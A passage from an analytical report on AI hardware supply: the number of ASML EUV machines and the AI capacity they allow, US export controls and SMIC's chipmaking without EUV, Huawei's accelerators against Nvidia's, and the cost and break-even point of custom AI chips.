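Forecasts of that output have risen quickly. In March, Patel expected about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and, after what he called a very aggressive expansion, a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML was considering making 110 in 2028.

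### Why output grows slowly

Money doesn't limit how many EUV machines ASML makes. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion, and the cost of the EUV machines needed to make its chips within a year at about $1.2 billion. The machines last for many years. Chip buyers could pay far more for them if that produced more machines.

The difficulty is that a few specialised suppliers make the main parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and another American site makes the stage that holds the mask. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors in small numbers, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. A defect in the coating or a tiny error in the curvature makes a mirror useless, and training someone to make one takes a long time.

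ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart to ship it on several aircraft. Rebuilding and testing it at the customer's factory takes many more months. The customer also needs a clean room for it, and Patel estimates that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. 张 reported that TSMC plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. TSMC's finance chief said equipment supply was tight.

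Suppliers have also been cautious because several past booms ended in a glut. Patel thinks each company in the supply chain plans for somewhat less demand than its customers do, so ASML's own suppliers expand much less than the AI labs would like. ASML's talks about orders for 2029 and 2030 should help, since a firm order makes it safer for a mirror maker to build another workshop.

### From a gigawatt to a number of machines

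Suppose a rack system holds 128 accelerators and draws 160 kilowatts. Each accelerator then accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the processors and network equipment, and racks drawing a gigawatt hold 800,000 accelerators.

If each accelerator has one reticle-sized die, a wafer yields about 41 working dies, as in the earlier example with a die yield of 70%. The accelerators then need about 19,600 N3 wafers. The racks also contain ordinary processors and network switches. If these use half as much N3 silicon as the accelerators, the total is about 29,500 wafers. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, they need about 590,000 exposures.

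Memory needs even more wafers. If each accelerator has six stacks of HBM with 12 memory dies in each, it uses 72 dies. A wafer holds about 520 dies of 120 square millimetres, and if 65% of them end up in a working stack, it supplies about 340 usable dies. The 800,000 accelerators then need about 169,000 memory wafers.

Memory chips use EUV for only a few layers. Patel's totals imply about five, and at that rate the memory adds about 845,000 exposures. More than half of the EUV work in this example therefore goes into memory, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete with TSMC for the EUV machines needed for AI.

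The number of machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips in one year is

$$\text{machines per gigawatt} = \frac{\text{exposures per gigawatt}}{\text{wafers per hour} \times \text{uptime} \times 8{,}760}$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Patel uses 75 wafers per hour and an uptime of 90%, so one machine makes about 590,000 exposures a year. The 1.4 million exposures in the example then need 2.4 machines.

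Patel did the same calculation for Nvidia's Rubin generation:

| Per gigawatt | Example above | Patel, for Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 29,500 | 55,000 |
| N5 wafers | left out | 6,000 |
| Memory wafers | 169,000 | 170,000 |
| EUV exposures | 1.4 million | 2 million |
| Machines working for a year | 2.4 | 3.4 (Patel rounds to 3.5) |

The memory figures agree almost exactly, partly by luck, because the two systems differ. Nearly all of the gap comes from the N3 wafers. Patel does not break down his figure of 55,000, but two changes would bring the example to the same number. If only half of the dies work, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range, the accelerators need 27,500 wafers. If the processors and switches use as much N3 silicon as the accelerators, the total is 55,000. Both changes are plausible for a new design with a lot of networking.

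The example also counts only the power that reaches the racks. Cooling and power conversion use electricity too, so a gigawatt drawn from the grid powers fewer chips, and making them takes fewer lithography machines.

### How many gigawatts a year

Patel estimated in March that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Starting from the midpoint of 275 and adding 65 in 2026 and 85 in 2027 gives 425 at the start of 2028. If ASML makes 110 in 2028 and again in 2029, there will be about 645 at the start of 2030. Each count excludes machines delivered later that year because installation takes months.

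The highest possible figure assumes that every EUV machine is used for AI chips, leaving none for phone or laptop chips. A more plausible upper limit assumes that other industries keep the machines they use now and all new machines go to AI. AI capacity then starts from the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the US to add in 2026, and each new machine adds to it. The low end of each range below assumes 3.4 machines per gigawatt, and the high end assumes 2.4.

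| Gigawatts of new AI capacity in the year | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Every EUV machine works for AI | 125 to 175 | 190 to 265 |
| AI gets every new machine | 65 to 80 | 130 to 170 |
| Recent growth continues | 75 | 280 |

The last row combines two growth rates from the previous section, 2.6 times a year for raw computing capacity and 1.34 times for energy efficiency. The power that AI uses therefore almost doubles each year (2.6/1.34 = 1.94). If yearly additions grow at the same rate from 20 gigawatts in 2026, they reach about 75 gigawatts in 2028 and 280 in 2030.

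On these numbers, lithography starts to slow the growth of AI computing around 2028. By 2030, AI would need more lithography machines than exist in total to stay on the recent trend. This fits Patel's view that ASML becomes the main constraint in 2028 or 2029, and that other parts of the supply chain matter more until then.

Growth would slow but not stop. The power capacity added each year would rise from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to between 130 and 170 in 2030, growing by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. If efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate, the computing capacity added each year would still grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.6 on the recent trend.

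Individual companies' plans look achievable on this basis, but they can't all be met at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel considers this reasonable, because he puts the ceiling at 200 gigawatts if all the machines were used for AI. Elon Musk has talked about launching 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Musk's target alone is above the plausible limit for 2028, and in 2030 his and Altman's targets together would leave little or nothing for Google, Anthropic and Meta.

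### Which assumptions matter most

The ceiling depends most on how fast the machines run. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* uses 230 wafers per hour, three times Patel's figure. At that speed and the same uptime, a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 1.1 machines. If every machine makes AI chips, the ceiling triples. If only the new machines do, it rises from 65 to about 155 gigawatts in 2028 and from 130 to about 355 gigawatts in 2030. Both new figures are above the recent trend, so lithography would hardly constrain AI before the end of the decade.

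The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. A rate like 230 describes a new machine under favourable conditions, but many installed machines are older, and difficult layers take longer because they need a higher dose of light. Live in the Future calculates that about 280 machines could supply 30 million advanced wafers a year, well above TSMC's total output on all its nodes. Chipmakers with that much spare capacity would also have little reason to ask ASML about machines for 2030. But nobody has published a measured average for the whole fleet, and Patel's 75 is a rough number from an interview.

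The machines can also get faster. Patel left future gains out of his estimate, although he expects ASML to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If average speed rose from 75 to 100 wafers per hour by 2030, the gain would be equivalent to 215 extra machines, or about two years of ASML's output at the 2028 rate. If ASML instead made 150 machines rather than 110 in both 2028 and 2029, the total at the start of 2030 would be only 12% higher. Upgrading installed machines may therefore add more AI computing capacity this decade than expanding ASML's factory would. Evertiq reported that ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than the company had expected.

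At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026 need about 68 machines, a quarter of those installed. If AI got every new machine, its share would rise to about two thirds by 2030. Manufacturers can't freely move machines between uses, though. TSMC is converting 5 nanometre lines to 3 nanometres, but a machine in an Intel factory doesn't add to the supply of HBM.

Newer nodes lower the limit when it is measured in gigawatts. A full N2P die draws 23% less power than an N3E die, so if logic accounts for 60% of an accelerator's power, a gigawatt would hold about 16% more accelerators. Patel's estimate of 3.4 EUV machines per gigawatt would then rise to 3.9, even if N2P needed no extra EUV layers. Each gigawatt would also do more computation, which makes gigawatts a somewhat misleading unit for comparing limits across years.

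## What happens to developers who cannot buy leading-edge chips?

Chinese AI developers provide the closest test of whether frontier AI needs leading-edge fabrication. Since October 2022, the US has restricted their access to advanced accelerators and to the factories and tools that make them. They now run many of their models on Chinese accelerators, which are made with older processes, use more electricity and are in short supply. But they still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips, so nobody has yet shown that a lab can get close to the frontier without leading-edge fabrication.

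### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export rules. These rules also apply to foreign companies such as TSMC, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and software.

| Item | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML cannot sell them to China |
| Foundry work | A foundry needs a licence to make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers |
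| HBM | Sales to China need a licence since December 2024 |
| Finished accelerators | Companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, need a licence wherever they operate |

The limit on accelerators depends on a chip's performance, not on who sells it. If Alibaba designed a custom chip for its own data centres, TSMC would need the same kind of licence to deliver it as Nvidia needs to sell a comparable GPU.

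A foundry can't easily tell what a customer's die will do, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer could order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something much more powerful. Contracts may also forbid the foundry to inspect the design file. BIS therefore chose to use the node and the number of transistors, which are easier to check.

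Under the 2025 rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved or authorised status. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. At the full logic density of TSMC's N3P process, 30 billion transistors take up about 134 square millimetres, or 16% of the reticle limit. A phone processor can fit within that transistor limit, but a frontier accelerator needs far more.

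The foundry must also fill in a vetting form for designers with only authorised status. The form covers whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. The foundry reports the designer, the products and the quantities to BIS every quarter.

The original list of 33 approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, but Broadcom was, so a design partner may help a new lab with export rules as well as engineering.

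BIS tightened the rules on 19 November 2026. Designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, can no longer rely on a transistor count. They need approved or authorised status, or the foundry needs a licence. The change has been explained as a response to Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia, which could split an AI chip into parts that each stayed below the transistor limit.

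The same rule restricts renting chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese lab could legally use restricted chips in a foreign data centre, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Supplying chips to a data centre now requires a licence if the data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model.

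Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading foundry, has only DUV machines, which can't print lines closer than about 71 nanometres apart. To get lines closer together than that, it prints them further apart and then multiplies their number.

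The factory coats the printed lines with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each line, halving the spacing. Doing this once is called double patterning, and doing it twice is called quadruple patterning. The walls form long parallel lines, and the factory needs further masks to cut them into the shapes of a circuit.

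*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. The fins that form its transistors are about 32 nanometres apart, which fits quadruple patterning, where lines are printed 128 nanometres apart and the spacing is halved twice. The finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart. Double patterning would need printed lines 65 nanometres apart, which is below the DUV limit, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for these wires too. Two coarser wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only double patterning.

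SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV, and about 224 million for TSMC's N3P. The finest wires on N+3 are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner warn that this comparison is cherry-picked. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes N+3 as a scaled version of a 7 nanometre process and not yet a true equivalent of a 5 nanometre one.

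Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5. One more wiring layer would have to shrink to about 35 nanometres. Double patterning would require each DUV exposure to print at 70 nanometres, just below the DUV limit, so this layer would also need quadruple patterning.

The extra steps can lower the yield, especially in the wiring layers, where it can collapse once the errors exceed what the design tolerates, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Huawei's designs suggest they are a problem. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 accelerator, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, and TSMC made many of the dies used. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve the yield.

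At the defect density used earlier for a young process (0.2 per square centimetre), the yield formula gives about 21 flawless dies per wafer at the larger size or 64 at the smaller. The smaller dies provide 1.8 times as much working silicon in total.

SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for chips on similar nodes at TSMC. SMIC's engineers therefore wait much longer to see the full effect of a change meant to improve yield.

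The chips also use more power than leading-edge chips. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of phone processors, Apple's low-power core did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better core design, so the comparison overstates the effect of the manufacturing process.

SMIC probably has enough wafer capacity for Huawei's accelerators. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million logic dies. At 64 good dies per wafer, that takes about 33,000 wafers, or a little over half a month of SMIC's capacity. If only 15% of the dies worked, it would still take less than two months. Phone chips and other designers' AI chips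 need the same production lines, and only some of those lines run N+3, but the supply of logic dies is unlikely to be Huawei's main constraint.

### Huawei's accelerators compared with Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts and the 950DT to generate answers, which needs faster memory. The prices are Epoch AI's rough assumptions.

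| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 million billion | 2 million billion | 13.5 million billion |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price | | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. At 8-bit arithmetic, the 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's more mature software also gets more out of each chip, so the gap is probably wider in practice.

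At Epoch AI's prices, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, while the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic. Huawei has since told customers that it is raising the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI used the price from before the increase, the 950DT now offers less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

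### Linking more and weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks closely enough that they can work on one model together, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 GPUs in a single rack. Huawei's next system, the SuperPod, will soon allow clusters of up to 100,000 chips.

Linking weak chips is much more practical for generating answers than for training, where arithmetic matters more and the chips spend more time exchanging data. Matching the 4-bit arithmetic of 72 B300s takes 486 Ascend 950DTs, but matching their memory bandwidth takes only 144.

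Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. Chip efficiency usually improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, so a data centre using Huawei's chips needs roughly 2.4 to 3.2 times as much electricity as one using Nvidia's to do the same work ($1.34^3$ to $1.34^4$), not counting any extra network equipment.

The extra electricity is affordable if the power is available. Doing the work of one 1,000-watt accelerator with older chips would add $2,900 to $4,600 to its three-year electricity bill of about $2,100. The chips cost much more than the electricity. Matching the arithmetic of one $40,000 B300 takes $135,000 of Ascends at $20,000 each. An operator with a fixed power supply has a worse problem, because a one-gigawatt site full of Ascends would do only as much work as a 310 to 420 megawatt site with current Nvidia chips.

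### How many accelerators China makes

The estimates of Huawei's output agree fairly well for past years and much less well for 2026.

| Year | Estimate | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Huawei, by SemiAnalysis | 507,000 |
| 2025 | Huawei, by SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI | 800,000 to 805,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan as reported in September 2025 | up to about 800,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei, by Epoch AI | 1.5 million |
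| 2026 | Cambricon's target | 500,000 |
| 2026 | Nvidia, by Epoch AI | 5.9 million |

The lower 2026 figure for Huawei comes from KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*, which reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 accelerators at two dies each. Epoch AI's higher estimate matches a later *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, also depends on SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that low yields and scarce HBM could keep the company from meeting its target.

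Huawei is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates.

Much of the production so far has also relied on foreign parts. The Decoder reported SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the controls. Those would be enough for 1.45 million two-die accelerators, more than Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before the new controls took effect. At eight stacks per accelerator, those could supply about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs.

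High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main limit. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators, the 950PRs, use slower memory similar to that in phones. About 510,000 more use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

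### Why Chinese models are still close to the frontier

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. They are only months behind the frontier, even though China's largest AI chipmaker produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Foreign chips explain a good part of Chinese labs' success. Labs such as DeepSeek still rely largely on Nvidia to train their models, and The Straits Times reported that modest numbers of Nvidia's most advanced chips still reach China through smuggling. Until November 2026, Chinese labs could also rent such chips abroad without breaking US export rules. To the extent that they trained on these chips, they were using leading-edge fabrication, so their success is weak evidence about whether it is necessary.

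Domestic chips seem good enough for inference. DeepSeek's planned data centre is strong evidence, since its 160,000 950DTs would have the memory bandwidth of about 80,000 B300s, though only the 4-bit arithmetic of about 24,000. This suggests a lab can serve a very good model on 7 nanometre chips if it can get enough of them and accepts the electricity bill. The data centre is weaker evidence about training.

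Another explanation is that Chinese developers use more efficient methods and so need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. If this were the main explanation, the case for leading-edge chips would be much weaker. But US labs can use efficient methods too, and a lab some months behind can learn from what the leaders have tried. Chinese labs are also still paying sharply higher prices for scarce accelerators, which suggests that better methods have not removed the need for them.

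A better test may come in 2027. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT, designed partly for training, in the first quarter, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). At about the same time, the new rule will make foreign chips harder to rent. If a Chinese lab then trains a model entirely on Ascends and stays within months of the frontier, the claim that frontier AI needs leading-edge chips will be hard to defend.

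### Whether the controls slow China down

Critics of the controls argue that they give China's chip industry the customers and the urgency it lacked. Before the controls, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer using its first EUV process. Huawei had little reason to help SMIC improve until the controls left it with no alternative to SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so sanctions on SMIC alone will become less effective. Huawei and Chinese universities are also developing their own chip design software.

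Nvidia's retreat has left the Chinese market to domestic suppliers. Deng (2026) wrote in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate it. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei has gained commercially, but a larger share of a market that Nvidia can't fully supply doesn't mean that China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls.

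The evidence that the controls slow China is stronger, at least until 2030. Huawei admits that it can't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Even if Huawei keeps to its published plans, its chips would trail Nvidia's by three to four years at the end of the decade.

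China's HBM production is growing quickly, but a widening gap in chip performance offsets much of the gain. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia a lead of about 100 times in total computing power, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia if it used only Chinese-made HBM. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise that to about 11%.

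## What does a custom chip cost, and when does it pay?

A lab that designs its own chip spends a large sum before it has a working one, then pays much less per chip than Nvidia would charge. On plausible figures, the lab recovers the design cost after about 40,000 chips, which together draw about 50 megawatts. The big labs are planning for gigawatts of computing capacity, so the design cost rarely stops them, and the greater risk is that the chip turns out slow or late.

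### One-off costs

Most of the one-off cost is staff. A lab needs architects and circuit designers, and a large team to check the design for mistakes, because nobody can fix a circuit once it is in silicon. The engineers also need specialised design software and license ready-made blocks for standard jobs such as the memory interface. The foundry then makes at least one mask for each of the 70 or so lithography layers and runs some test wafers. A serious error found at this stage means new masks and months of delay. Meanwhile, another team writes the compiler and other software needed to run models on the chip.

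Labs don't publish these costs, and TSMC doesn't publish its mask prices. Khan and Mann's 2020 model gives a rough estimate of $108 in design costs per 5 nanometre chip over an assumed run of five million, which implies about $540 million per design. A 3 or 2 nanometre design has more transistors and stricter layout rules, which raises the cost. But an accelerator repeats the same core many times, so it should need less design work than a phone processor with dozens of different parts.

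The examples below use $500 million, an illustrative figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It would pay for 500 engineers at $500,000 a year each for 16 months ($333 million), plus $167 million for software, licences, masks and tests. How much is paid up front depends on the contract, since a design partner such as Broadcom can instead recover its engineering costs in the price of each chip.

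### The cost of each chip

TSMC discloses its revenue from each node but not its wafer prices, so all public figures for them are estimates or leaks. Epoch AI assumes a median of $20,000 for a 3 nanometre wafer in 2024 and 2025. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce put a 3 nanometre wafer at $25,000 to $27,000 and a 2 nanometre (N2) wafer at about $30,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for a wafer made on A16, the process after N2.

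TSMC's disclosed revenue provides a check on the price of a 3 nanometre wafer. TSMC earned about $25.6 billion from these wafers in 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped 1.19 million of them, for an average of about $21,600 per wafer.

Prices have risen since then. 董 reports in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%* that TSMC raised the price of some 3 nanometre wafers by up to 15% in mid-2026, and that 2 nanometre wafers start at $30,000, 10 to 20% more than 3 nanometre ones. This makes about $25,000 a sensible figure for a 3 nanometre wafer in late 2026.

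*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported that TSMC plans a further rise of 5 to 10% on advanced nodes for 2027, plus a premium of 10 to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) added that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance.

None of this changes the cost of an accelerator much. With 41 working accelerators per wafer, as in the earlier example, a $25,000 wafer adds $610 to the cost of each. A 25% price rise adds another $150. Moving instead to a $30,000 2 nanometre wafer adds about $120, or somewhat more while yields are still low, which is a small increase for a chip that does more work per watt.

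Memory costs far more than the logic die. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent on chip components.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion (55%) | $31.5 billion (60%) |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion (18%) | $8.3 billion (16%) |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion (14%) | $7.0 billion (13%) |
| Boards, power delivery and other parts | $2.8 billion (13%) | $5.3 billion (10%) |
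| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, HBM's share of component cost rose more steeply, from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, mainly because each chip now carries more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much as the older H200.

Epoch AI estimates that the components of one H200 cost $3,480. A 5 nanometre wafer that costs $17,500 and yields 41 working accelerators adds $427 to the cost of each, or 12% of the total, which is consistent with the share in the table. Epoch AI notes that these totals cover only the accelerator and its board, not network switches, ordinary processors, racks, cooling or the building. According to Shan and colleagues, the network that joins the chips into one machine accounts for about 10% of the cost of OpenAI's Jalapeño system.

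A lab that works with a design partner pays the partner's price, which is well above the cost of the components. Epoch AI's figures for Google's TPU give an idea of the gap. It estimates that Broadcom would earn about $5.46 billion from TPUs in its second fiscal quarter of 2026 and that about 441,000 TPUs shipped in the first calendar quarter, or roughly $12,400 per chip. The two periods overlap only partly, and the uncertainty in the number of chips alone gives a range of $8,700 to $20,900. Epoch AI also derives the number of chips from revenue using its own price assumptions, so $12,400 is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

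### Whose profit a custom chip avoids

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that margin, a product it sells for $30,000 costs it, on average, about $7,600 to make and deliver. Research and all other operating expenses took only 8% of revenue, because Nvidia spreads its design costs over millions of chips. That left an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 67%.

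TSMC and Broadcom are also very profitable. TSMC had a gross margin of 66.4% and an operating margin of 58.7% in the third quarter (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Broadcom (2026) reported an operating profit of $16.0 billion for the quarter to 2 August, which is 54% of its $29.6 billion revenue.

Broadcom's 54% margin probably overstates its margin on custom chips. Software brought in 30% of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026), and software usually has much higher margins than hardware. Broadcom's AI revenue also includes network switches. Shan and colleagues describe Broadcom's margins as high, but lower than Nvidia's.

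A custom chip saves a lab only part of the profit that suppliers earn on its chips. The lab stops paying Nvidia's margin but starts paying Broadcom's, and it pays TSMC and the memory makers either way.

The two largest margins, TSMC's and Nvidia's, have slipped a little. TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter from 67.7% in the second (TSMC, 2026) because it shipped more 2 nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% in its next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At 71%, Nvidia would still keep $21,300 of a $30,000 price before operating expenses.

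A large lab could also do the design partner's work itself. Suppose this added $300 million to the one-off cost and cut the price of each chip from $12,000 to $8,000. The lab would recover the extra money after 75,000 chips ($300 million divided by $4,000). These inputs are guesses, but the example suggests why a company might start with Broadcom and take over more of the work once it knows how many chips it needs.

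### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of a custom chip, $c$ the cost of each unit, $P$ the price of a merchant chip, and $r$ the custom chip's performance relative to the merchant chip. A lab that buys $N$ custom chips pays $F + Nc$. To get the same amount of computing from merchant chips it would need only $rN$ of them, at a cost of $rNP$. The two costs are equal when

$$N = \frac{F}{rP - c}$$

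Suppose $F$ = $500 million, $P$ = $30,000, $c$ = $12,000 and $r$ = 0.8. Each custom chip replaces $24,000 worth of merchant chips and costs $12,000, so it saves $12,000. The lab breaks even after about 41,700 chips. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Jalapeño's racks, those chips would draw about 52 megawatts.

The next table changes one input at a time. The two values for $c$ are the ends of the range for TPUs, and $40,000 is Epoch AI's rough price for Nvidia's B300. The other values are illustrative.

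| Change | Saving per chip | Break-even (chips) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | 41,700 | 52 MW |
| $F$ = $250 million | $12,000 | 20,800 | 26 MW |
| $F$ = $1 billion | $12,000 | 83,300 | 104 MW |
| $P$ = $40,000 | $20,000 | 25,000 | 31 MW |
| $P$ = $20,000 | $4,000 | 125,000 | 156 MW |
| $c$ = $8,700 | $15,300 | 32,700 | 41 MW |
| $c$ = $20,900 | $3,100 | 161,300 | 202 MW |
| $r$ = 1.0 | $18,000 | 27,800 | 35 MW |
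| $r$ = 0.5 | $3,000 | 166,700 | 208 MW |
| $r$ = 0.4 | $0 | never | |

Doubling a chip's one-off cost only doubles its break-even volume, but lowering its performance from 80% of its rival's to 50% quadruples that volume. At 40%, the chip can't break even at any volume. A lab should therefore worry much more about performance than about the design budget.

What counts as relative performance depends on the rival and on the task. Jalapeño's second version can do 13.4 million billion 4-bit operations a second, almost exactly as many as the B300. With $r$ = 1, $P$ = $40,000 and the TPU's $12,400 as a stand-in for Jalapeño's cost, the break-even point falls to about 18,100 chips, or 23 megawatts. (Jalapeño uses newer memory than those TPUs, so it may well cost more.)

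But most of OpenAI's chips will arrive when Nvidia is selling Rubin, and a Rubin package has two dies that can each do 17.5 million billion operations a second. Against Rubin, $r$ is only 0.38 for arithmetic, so a custom chip that costs $12,400 saves money only if a Rubin package costs more than about $32,400. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for generating answers. Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes a second and Rubin about 20, so $r$ is close to 0.8.

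Nvidia can also cut $P$. In the first illustration, a cut from $30,000 to $15,000 would eliminate the saving. If the chip costs Nvidia $7,600, its gross margin would still be about 50%. Nvidia has little reason to do this while it can sell everything it makes, since a general price cut of that size would halve its revenue. A lab that commits to a custom chip is still betting that merchant prices will stay high for the two or three years until the chip arrives.

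### What the formula leaves out

A design lasts only one or two years before newer chips overtake it, so the lab has to pay something like $F$ again for each new one. At $500 million every 18 months, it needs about 28,000 chips a year to break even. Some work carries over, including much of the software, but masks and layout don't.

Apple has run a custom chip programme for longer than any AI lab. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Apple employs more than 8,000 chip engineers and saves over $7 billion a year by not buying chips from Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom. That is about $875,000 per engineer, probably enough to cover their pay and tools if those costs haven't already been subtracted. But Apple sells around 200 million iPhones a year, so its demand for chips is far steadier than that of a lab whose needs change with each new model.

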